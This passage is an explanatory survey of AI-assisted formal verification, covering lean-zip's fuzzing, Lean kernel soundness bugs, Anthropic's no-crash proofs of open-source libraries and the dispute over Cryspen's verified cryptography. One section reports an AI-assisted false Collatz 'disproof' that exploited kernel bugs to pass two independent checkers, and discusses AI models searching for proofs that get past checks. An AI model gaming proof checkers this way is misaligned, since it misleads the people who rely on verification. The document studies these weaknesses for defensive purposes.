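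After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found four inputs that caused crashes. Gopinathan traced two bugs, neither of which was a memory error in lean-zip's own code.

The proofs only partly explain the absence of memory errors. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, and the agent gave this as the reason in its report. The archive reader had no theorems, yet it had no memory errors of its own either. Gopinathan reports only crashes and memory errors. A violation of the round-trip theorem would more likely produce wrong data, which this kind of fuzzing can miss.

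Both bugs involve a number in the header of a ZIP archive that gives the length of the compressed data. Lean-zip's archive reader requested that many bytes without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a length of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip tool checks the size first.

A larger number caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, 24 of them for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, reads the file into that space and overwrites the memory after it. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this bug.

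The crash was in the archive reader, which no theorem covered, so it did not contradict anything the proofs assumed. The round-trip theorem, which concerns compress and decompress, is still true. The mistake was assuming that "verified" applied to the whole package. Gopinathan himself expected the stripped code to be "purely the verified code". Even a proof that the archive reader always returns either the files or an error would have missed this bug, because Lean's logic does not represent running out of memory.

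The overflow is more serious for verification, because the runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. Gopinathan compares his results with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues fuzzed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages, but some in the part that the proof did not cover.

De Moura hopes that engineers will eventually rebuild the main layers of software from verified components whose proofs fit together. Until then, most verified components will be part of programs like the archive reader.

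### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks every step of every proof. In the summer of 2026 several people found bugs that made it unsound. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

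Three days after that fix, on July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the disproof. On July 28, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after his report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

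The bug concerned inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. The tree type then occurs inside another type, "list", and Lean's kernel handles this nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If a parameter was not used in any of the type's fields, it dropped out of the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it, so the kernel could miss a meaningless expression in that position. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, but a program can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

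Nanoda did check that position, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. The disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never examined and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

Using several checkers assumes that they rarely make the same mistake. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but a capable AI model can search for a proof that gets past more than one. "This is going to keep happening", De Moura commented, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). But Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked. So far, there is much more evidence about what AI models can do when somebody wants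 a false proof than about what they do when asked for a real one. In any case, Lean-zip's proofs are easy to recheck, since a proof that relied on a kernel bug would fail in a repaired kernel.

### When compiled code disagrees with the logic

The security firm Trail of Bits produced an even shorter bogus proof without any bug in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploits a function that extracts part of a text string. If the requested part starts at an astronomically large position, past the end of the string, Lean's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

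Normally this would not affect a proof, because the kernel works from the logical definition. But Lean's native_decide feature runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof. Trail of Bits used the logical definition to prove that the piece was empty and native_decide to prove that it was not. The firm then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction, and Lean's editor marked the proof as complete. The developers fixed the function within five days.

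Lean can print all the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem, and most proofs depend on at most three standard ones. Anyone who listed this proof's axioms would have noticed a fourth, which native_decide had added and which amounts to trusting the compiler.

A mathematician can reject proofs that use that extra axiom, but this doesn't protect someone who runs lean-zip, because its theorems are about logical definitions and the computer runs compiled code. A mismatch of this kind in a function for handling bytes could make the program return wrong data even though the theorem is true and its axiom listing doesn't include the extra axiom. One way to avoid this is to prove theorems about the compiled code itself. AI agents have done this for a small program that plays the counting game FizzBuzz. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) reports 1,053 lines of assembly and a Lean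 theorem covering every byte the program prints.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof, especially one that an AI model wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
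2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Even compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends isolating such AI-generated code from the rest of the computer, since it could in theory delete files.

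An axiom listing helps with the third question, but a malicious file can interfere with what Lean displays. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the AI model's goal was. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that takes the theorem from a file written by the user and the proof from a separate file supplied by the AI model. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can add nanoda as a second checker.

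The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator alone would not have stopped the Collatz disproof. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and proved, under Breitner's close supervision, that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of "false". De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's compiler or runtime could still introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler error would now have to affect both languages in the same way.

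Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) he writes that he knows of no case in which one detected a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which programs can create theorems only by calling the kernel's rules, so there is no need to store proofs, which take up a lot of memory. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But Selsam found these bugs by searching for them, not because somebody had offered a false proof as genuine. The stronger argument for storing proofs is that a separate process can check them without interference from the code that produced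 them.

Each of the errors found in 2026 needs a different check:

| Error | Assumption that failed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-zip crashes on a ZIP file that overstates its size | The proofs cover the archive reader | A list of the functions that have theorems |
| Buffer overflow in the runtime | The runtime manages memory correctly | Fuzzing, or a proof about the runtime |
| "Proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | Compiled code agrees with the logical definition | A listing of axioms |
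| "Disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | The kernel rejects every invalid proof | Another kernel without a matching bug |

None of this answers Buzzard's first question. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements are too long to judge at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups, as stated by the AI company Axiom Math, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He says that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

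That is good evidence against a statement being accidentally false, because a false statement has no proof. But a statement that is accidentally too weak may be very easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis in effect replaced "p + q equals n" with "p + q minus n is zero", so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even n from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the weakened statement is true. Among 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 were a solution to the original equation only for 6.

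A formal proof can also be valid without confirming the written argument that came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, contend that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That is a loss for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true. It matters less for software, where users need the right theorem about the program and seldom care how it is proved.

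### Thompson's compiler and the proofs nobody reads

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument for distrusting the tools that build and run a program in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a C compiler altered to add a secret password when it compiled the login program, and to add both alterations when it compiled a compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, because the compiled compiler would keep reinserting them. Inspecting the source code of the login program or the compiler would not reveal the secret password.

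A proof about source code has the same blind spot, and the overflow in Lean's runtime is an unintentional example. Using two kernels compiled by different compilers is a sensible response, since Thompson's attack would have to succeed in both. The Collatz disproof shows that this makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Proofs that extend to the compiled code, as seL4's do, remove the need to trust the compiler, but Thompson observed that a similar trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in the microcode that controls the processor.

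Five years earlier, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, finding mistakes as they go. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so a verified program would not deserve the confidence that people have in a theorem.

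They were right that people would not read such proofs, but their conclusion does not follow, because a machine can check every step more reliably than a human reader can. That is still true after the bugs of 2026, which people found and repaired quickly and which took deliberate effort to exploit. Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, and lean-zip's developers do not need to read a new proof each time an agent speeds up the code.

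The social process has instead moved to the things a proof depends on. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda as an independent check on Lean, Jeremy Chen reported a bug in it, and Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a few lines that others could inspect. Breitner says a public collection of Lean checkers now has 36 entries. All these people were examining a kernel that thousands of proofs share, which is a better use of their time than reading the proofs one by one.

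De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also observed that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal. That objection still stands, and proof checkers do not address it. For example, lean-zip's one-line round-trip theorem is equally true of a program that copies its input, and a person has to read the theorem to notice this.

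## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

Lean-zip was a new program, so Claude could write it in a language made for proofs. Most of the software people depend on already exists, much of it in C, and rewriting it all would take enormous effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) instead describes proofs about the compiled code of existing libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude proved that 239 test programs, which exercise 123 libraries, do not crash on any input under 64 MB.

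Anthropic partnered with Theorem, a startup that uses AI for verification. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier demonstration, Theorem had AI translate 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and then proved each translation equivalent to the original.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, a developer writes an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads XML files, the entry point might pass the bytes to the parser as if they were a file. The fuzzer calls the entry point repeatedly with different bytes and checks for crashes.

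An entry point is already most of a formal specification. It fixes which code runs and how the input reaches it, and the fuzzer has a criterion for failure. Only the claim about every input is missing. In simplified form, the theorem is

for every input d, if size(d) < 64 MB, then the program run on d exits normally

A program exits normally if it ends without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code because they expect it always to hold, and the program stops if it does not. Memory-safety errors are listed separately from crashes because the processor often does not detect them. For example, a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may overwrite the neighbouring data and keep running.

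The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can only sample them. A proof can cover them all. For example, Gopinathan found an overflow in Lean's runtime, which reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes, and a proof that this code is safe would have to hold for every n. Fuzzers can find this bug because they deliberately try extreme values, but that doesn't help them find a bug that depends on an ordinary number.

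A proof treats n as an unknown. At the step where the program writes n bytes, the prover has to show that the reserved space is at least that large, which requires n + 24 to be less than 2⁶⁴. If nothing earlier in the program guarantees this, the proof fails, and a programmer can use the missing inequality to find the bug. If the programmer then adds a check that n is no larger than the input file, which is under 64 MB, n + 24 cannot wrap round and the step can be proved for every n at once.

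Loops need an extra step because the number of repetitions depends on the input. The prover searches for a condition that holds before the first repetition and that each repetition preserves, such as "the program has written i bytes so far, and i is at most n". The condition then holds after any number of repetitions, by the same kind of induction used to show that insertion sort works on lists of every length.

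### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude proved these theorems about binaries for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions. A formal model of such a processor describes its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on), its memory, and the effect of each instruction on both. For example, the rule for addition adds two registers and drops anything beyond 64 bits, so proofs have to account for sums that wrap round. The model also includes the relevant behaviour of Linux, such as how it handles requests for memory, and gives the program a fixed amount of memory.

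In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the main reasons for verifying binaries. The compiler does not have to be trusted, and one formal model covers programs in any language, including hand-written machine code. That model can also be smaller than a model of a full programming language. Anthropic and Theorem used static binaries, which contain all the code a program uses, including the standard library, so a fault like the one in Lean's runtime would be in code that the verification covers.

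The alternative is to describe the source code in the proof assistant, but then somebody has to check that the description is right. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) does this for the program that runs almost all Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 copied the program's C functions into Lean line by line, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. By November, a second AI agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total. An error in a copy could mean that the theorems about that function don't apply to Python. Proofs about binaries all rely on one description of the processor, so an error there could affect every proof, but there is much less to check.

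Proofs about compiled code are long because the code has lost the names and structure that help a reader follow the source. The 239 theorems took about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

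Such a project would have been impractical before AI. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the team behind the seL4 microkernel wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C and spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation. The new proofs are roughly a thousand times as long as seL4's would be at 20 lines per line of C, although machine-written proofs are probably wordier.

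Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thought it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. That looks too confident after the Collatz disproof. For the crash proofs, a mistake in the formal model of Linux or RISC-V seems more likely than the checker accepting an invalid proof, because Rocq cannot compare that model with a real machine. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and the components they assume to be correct, and has invited others to check them.

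### Hundreds of bugs on the way

A proof attempt can fail because the theorem is false. Langley describes the "galling experience" of working on a proof for hours before realising this. Finding that the theorem is false is useful to a security team, because it means the program has a bug.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML parser libexpat, is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years despite automatic testing.

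This is strong evidence that fuzzing misses bugs, but weaker evidence that proof was needed to find them. Anthropic itself points out that AI models now find bugs easily. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same budget to look for bugs without proving anything, and it might do just as well. But it could not establish that no crashing input under 64 MB remains, which matters most to someone defending a program, since an attacker needs only one such input.

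### The conditions on the guarantee

The headline of Smith's (2026) article, "Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries", is broader than the theorems. Each theorem concerns a particular test program under particular conditions, so a crash outside those conditions would not contradict it.

| Condition | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB | A 32-bit counter overflows on a file of several gigabytes |
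| The program has a single thread | Two threads change the same data at once |
| The binary is static | A program loads a different version of a library when it starts |
| Memory is fixed | The program mishandles a shortage on a machine with less memory |
| The processor is a RISC-V | The same source code behaves differently on a laptop |
| Execution starts at the test's entry point | An application calls a function that the test never reaches |

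Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, an application can refuse files of 64 MB or more, and many applications would never need files that large.

The choice of RISC-V is more of a problem, because most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM chips. In C, a variable of type char holds one byte, and the compiler determines whether it can be negative. Compilers for Linux normally treat it as unsigned on RISC-V and signed on x86, so the same byte can be 200 on RISC-V and −56 on x86. If a program uses that byte as an index into a 256-entry table, the RISC-V version works, but the x86 version reads memory before the start of the table. A proof about the RISC-V binary would be correct but would miss this error. It would also miss errors in the separate fast routines that many libraries have for x86, because a RISC-V binary doesn't include them.

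Most bugs in C code are not like this, so a proof for RISC-V is still good evidence about other processors. An actual proof for those processors requires repeating the work. On October 30, Leip announced what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process running an x86 binary of this kind. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions.

The biggest restriction is probably that the proofs cover only about two entry points per library, while a library may offer dozens of functions and settings. An application can also misuse a library in ways a well-written test never does, such as giving it a buffer shorter than the stated length. Lean-zip's archive reader was a similar gap.

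If Claude had to repair a library, the theorem holds for the repaired version, so it helps users only after the maintainers accept the change and the users install it. Claude found no proof for some other entry points, which may or may not contain bugs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these.

### Bugs that do not crash

In software testing, an oracle is a rule or procedure for deciding whether a result is wrong. Fuzzers use crashes as their oracle because a crash is almost always wrong, whatever the program is for. The 239 theorems depend on the same fact, so nobody had to work out what an XML parser or an image decoder should do before asking Claude to prove that it doesn't crash.

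Many serious bugs have no such oracle. Suppose a bank's program transfers money as follows:

1. It checks that the amount is no larger than the sender's balance.
2. It subtracts the amount from the sender's balance.
3. It adds the amount to the recipient's balance.

If the sender enters −100, the check succeeds. Subtracting −100 gives the sender 100 more, and the recipient loses 100. The program exits normally without a memory error, so the crash theorem would be true of it. A sensible extra property, that the total amount of money stays the same, would also be true. To rule out the theft, someone has to specify that a transfer never reduces the recipient's balance, or that amounts must be positive.

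This is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The study, published on December 2, compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both known and new, and the simplest methods worked best. But a language model's failure to find logic bugs does not prove that there are none, because the model's judgement takes the place of a specification and may be wrong about what the program is for.

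As a middle course, an AI model can write down the rules it infers and then test them. In earlier work by Anthropic, an agent inferred properties that Python code should have and wrote tests for them with Hypothesis, a tool that generates inputs automatically. A round trip like lean-zip's is a common property to test. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. People reviewed each one before reporting it, because a test could also fail if the agent had inferred the wrong rule.

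Andrews and Zhang's work on Python gives a rough idea of what share of bugs a theorem about crashes misses. It produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory from ordinary code. The other 87% would not violate such a theorem. Most of the 418 are small, though, and the percentage would differ for other programs. The 55 may well be the worst for security, because they include memory errors.

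### What cheaper proof changes

The proofs for the 239 entry points covered the same failures that fuzzers had sought for years, but for all inputs instead of a sample. Making proofs easier to produce may also let people check code more often. A proof about a binary applies only to one exact sequence of instructions, which changes with a new release or even a new version of the compiler. The seL4 team had to organise its proofs carefully so that it could adapt them when the code changed. Langley suggests that such care may matter much less with enough automation, since an AI model can write a new proof.

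The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a similar case. Volunteers spent a year verifying parts of the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. They wrote 725 harnesses, which set up a function for a verification tool called Kani, and 694 of these came with a contract stating what the function should do. Progress on contracts levelled off around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. An Amazon tool then generated harnesses automatically and raised the number about tenfold. But without a written contract, an automatic harness can only check for general faults such as crashes, so the typical check probably became less specific.

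The properties being proved may be changing too. Anthropic also had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. A program that merely copies its input would satisfy lean-zip's round-trip theorem but not this standard. Google DeepMind went further still. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties, such as authentication, for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

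In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved with Verus that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. Python has no precise written definition, so this specification could be wrong. Because the proof already covered the code, random testing served mainly to check the specification. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, roughly 850, as known edge cases.

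All these projects could start from something that people had already written, whether a standard, a protocol or a working program to imitate. When proofs take less work, projects with such a starting point can prove richer properties. The bank has no equivalent unless somebody writes out its rules, and a faster prover doesn't help with that. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They think that letting an AI model formalise a program and prove things about it is an excellent way to find bugs, but that it does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?"

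Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also sees people shifting from asking how to prove a given property to asking which properties they can prove. The danger is that they will settle for whichever property is easiest to state. Absence of crashes is a good first choice, because it needs almost no specification and crashes can be severe. But a program that never crashes could still let strangers empty the accounts of the bank's customers. Preventing that requires a rule about transfers. An AI model might draft the rule from a plain-language description, but someone at the bank would still have to approve it.

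## Encryption libraries sold as verified, and the flaws found in them

Standards bodies publish step-by-step descriptions of encryption algorithms, so encryption software has the written starting point that the bank lacked. Ordinary users also run verified encryption, because Firefox and Linux include code from a verified library called HACL*. In 2026, flaws in two newer libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, led to a public dispute about what "verified" should mean to a buyer.

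Libcrux and hpke-rs both come from the company Cryspen, which some documents call CE Labs. Libcrux is a collection of encryption algorithms in Rust. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised it as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key, and some of Signal's software depends on it.

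*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications and proofs inside the verification boundary. Nadim Kobeissi is a cryptographer at the security firm Symbolic Software, whose blog explains many of the flaws in detail. By April, the firm had documented sixteen flaws in six of Cryspen's projects, according to *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026).

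### Flaws in code that no proof covered

One of the nine flaws caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. This newer part of Signal's protocol keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The flaw concerned endianness, the order in which a program stores the bytes of a number. If one program stores the number 1 as the bytes 00 01, a program that expects the opposite order reads it as 256. Libcrux has separate versions of some routines for different processors, called backends, and their byte orders did not match. A test that encrypts and decrypts with the same backend can easily miss this, because the two mistakes cancel out.

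Hpke-rs had a flaw in how it counted messages. HPKE uses the message number to produce a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. The standard allows numbers up to 2⁹⁶ − 1, but hpke-rs stored them in 32 bits. Its overflow check compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach, so the counter went back to zero after 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion. Rust stops the program when this happens in a debug build, but the release builds that people use continued without an error.

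The ciphers in question turn the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, k, and combine it with the message m using exclusive or (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If two messages have the same nonce, they also have the same k, so

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages in this way cancels out the key, and can then read one message by knowing or guessing the other. The fix took one line of code. Few users were probably at risk, because an application sending a thousand messages a second under one key would take 50 days to become vulnerable.

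Other flaws were in wrappers, the unverified code through which an application calls a verified routine. In a related Cryspen package, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for tampered messages, but the wrapper crashed when it received the error. The line that would have handled the error properly was commented out. In libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, the verifier is supposed to reject signatures containing numbers that are too large, but because of a wrong constant, this check could never reject anything.

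As with the bug in lean-zip's archive reader, the theorems remained true in all of these cases, and the faulty code was outside what they covered. The flaws inside the verified code are more awkward for Cryspen because they concern the proofs themselves.

### Correct code and a wrong specification

ML-KEM is the US standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. It works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, and saves space by squeezing each of them into d bits. The receiver turns the compressed value y back into an approximation of the original:

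Decompress(y) = round(3329 · y / 2ᵈ)

Cryspen's formal specification had a rounding error in its decompression function. To round with whole-number arithmetic, a program adds half the divisor, divides, and drops the remainder. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the compression function just above it, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, zero should decompress to zero, but the specification gave 1,664/16 = 104.

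The specification and the standard disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software lists, though it writes that they do so for all five. For d = 11, the two formulas give different answers for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs, and they agree when the input is zero.

The Rust code used the right formula, so this error gave no user a wrong key. Trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake, because the code and the incorrect definition give different answers and no valid proof could show that they agree. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that a completed proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The mistake survived from August 2024 because Cryspen's build system "admitted" the proof, meaning that it accepted the claim without checking it.

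The specification also left out a conversion step in the encryption algorithm. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form, in which multiplication is fast, and has to convert the result back before adding it to polynomials in ordinary form. The Rust code was right here too, and a comment beside it described the step correctly in English.

The third flaw was a false lemma, an intermediate result that a larger proof relies on. A function in libcrux extracts 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, and the lemma stated that each fits in a single bit. A programmer had apparently copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers. The proof language, F*, should have rejected the lemma, but the build system included this file in a list of slow modules that it accepted without checking by default. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on full checking. Cryspen's status page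 nevertheless listed the file as verified for correctness.

The last of the four was an error in an axiom, so checking every proof would not have caught it. F* cannot check what a processor does, so libcrux relies on axioms that describe certain Intel instructions, including the AVX2 instructions, which process several numbers at once. For ML-DSA, the axiom describing multiplication was wrong. A proof checker assumes that axioms are true, so it would accept a proof that used this one even if the conclusion was false for the real processor. To find such an error, someone has to compare the axiom with the processor's manual or behaviour.

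### Translating Rust for the prover

Libcrux is written in Rust, but many of its proofs are in F*, so Cryspen first translates the code with a tool called hax. The translation has 35 phases. As with the Lean copy of Python, an error in any of them could mean that the theorems do not apply to the real program. For example, if a translator turned a 32-bit counter into a whole number of unlimited size, one could prove that the counter never returns to zero, although the real one does so after 4.3 billion steps.

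Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, looked for places where hax or its supporting libraries might let a security flaw through. Some translation phases distorted details that matter for security. Some operations had no proved description of their results, and programmers could insert facts without proof. Kobeissi built five examples, each containing a security gap, based on ML-DSA, ML-KEM and two older algorithms. All five compiled, passed functional tests and went through hax without a warning.

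These are demonstrations by someone who was trying to deceive the tool, not flaws that Kobeissi found in libcrux. A programmer making honest mistakes would be much less likely to hit such a gap. The demonstrations better show what could happen if the person or AI model writing the code had a reason to get a faulty program approved.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on February 12, a week after the first findings appeared. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he argues that verification removes whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows and lost carries in arithmetic, from large parts of a program, so that reviewers and testers can concentrate on the rest. He does not claim that verified libraries have no bugs, and he calls manual review and testing just as essential for them as for other libraries.

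His best evidence is HACL*, which he helped to create. Its 245,000 lines of verified F* code compile to 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs connect this code to the surrounding system. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for instance in the handling of endianness on machines that the project did not test. Most of the known bugs therefore came from the stubs, which make up little more than 1% of the generated code. Firefox and Linux use the library, so many people had reason to examine the other 99%.

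Bhargavan also acknowledges that the proofs require users to trust F*, the compilers, the system libraries and any unverified code. With libcrux, they must trust hax too. He describes libcrux as a young library that Cryspen has not fully verified, with version numbers still below 0.1, and says the repository records which modules have proofs. He takes the blame for a November 2025 bug that made the same starting value produce different keys on different ARM computers. The bug was in a substitute routine for processors that lack special instructions for the hash function SHA-3. The routine passed on the wrong arguments, and he missed this because he had tested only on newer machines, which never used it.

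Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bhargavan writes that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software disputes this, at least for the slow modules, based on its reading of the build files, which anyone can check. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has proofs that are actually checked. Cryspen's status page conflicts with the build system, which is a plain error in its documentation.

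His statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" is harder to judge. On the same day, Symbolic Software announced the two errors in the ML-KEM specification and the false lemma. None of them made the Rust code wrong, so the statement may be literally true. But Bhargavan counts specification errors among HACL*'s bugs, and by that standard libcrux had bugs too. The word "verified" is also odd for code whose proof nobody has run.

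Symbolic Software complains that the reply does not address four of six vulnerabilities, including the repeated nonce and the missing check in hpke-rs for an all-zero shared secret. An attacker can force such a secret by supplying certain public keys, and the HPKE standard requires programs to reject it. The complaint is mostly fair, since the reply never mentions hpke-rs, but one of the four is the crashing wrapper, which the firm added to its published findings only on March 7.

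The rest of the dispute concerns how Cryspen described its product. Both sides accept that the proofs cover only part of the software, and Symbolic Software calls verification valuable when suppliers describe it honestly. In his 2025 slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan describes libcrux's ML-KEM and ML-DSA as formally verified without saying which parts, though he warns that compilers can introduce leaks that the source-level checks will not prevent. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Cryspen says that its proofs cover only the core of Signal's new code. Customers who saw only the advertising would have missed these limits, which a careful reader could find. Bhargavan writes that one should resist simplifying such guarantees for a larger audience, and that Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation.

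Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified encryption library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including whether they documented the boundary systematically and ran the proofs automatically. This suggests that such gaps are normal in verified software and that suppliers can do much to make them visible.

### Two earlier bug hunts

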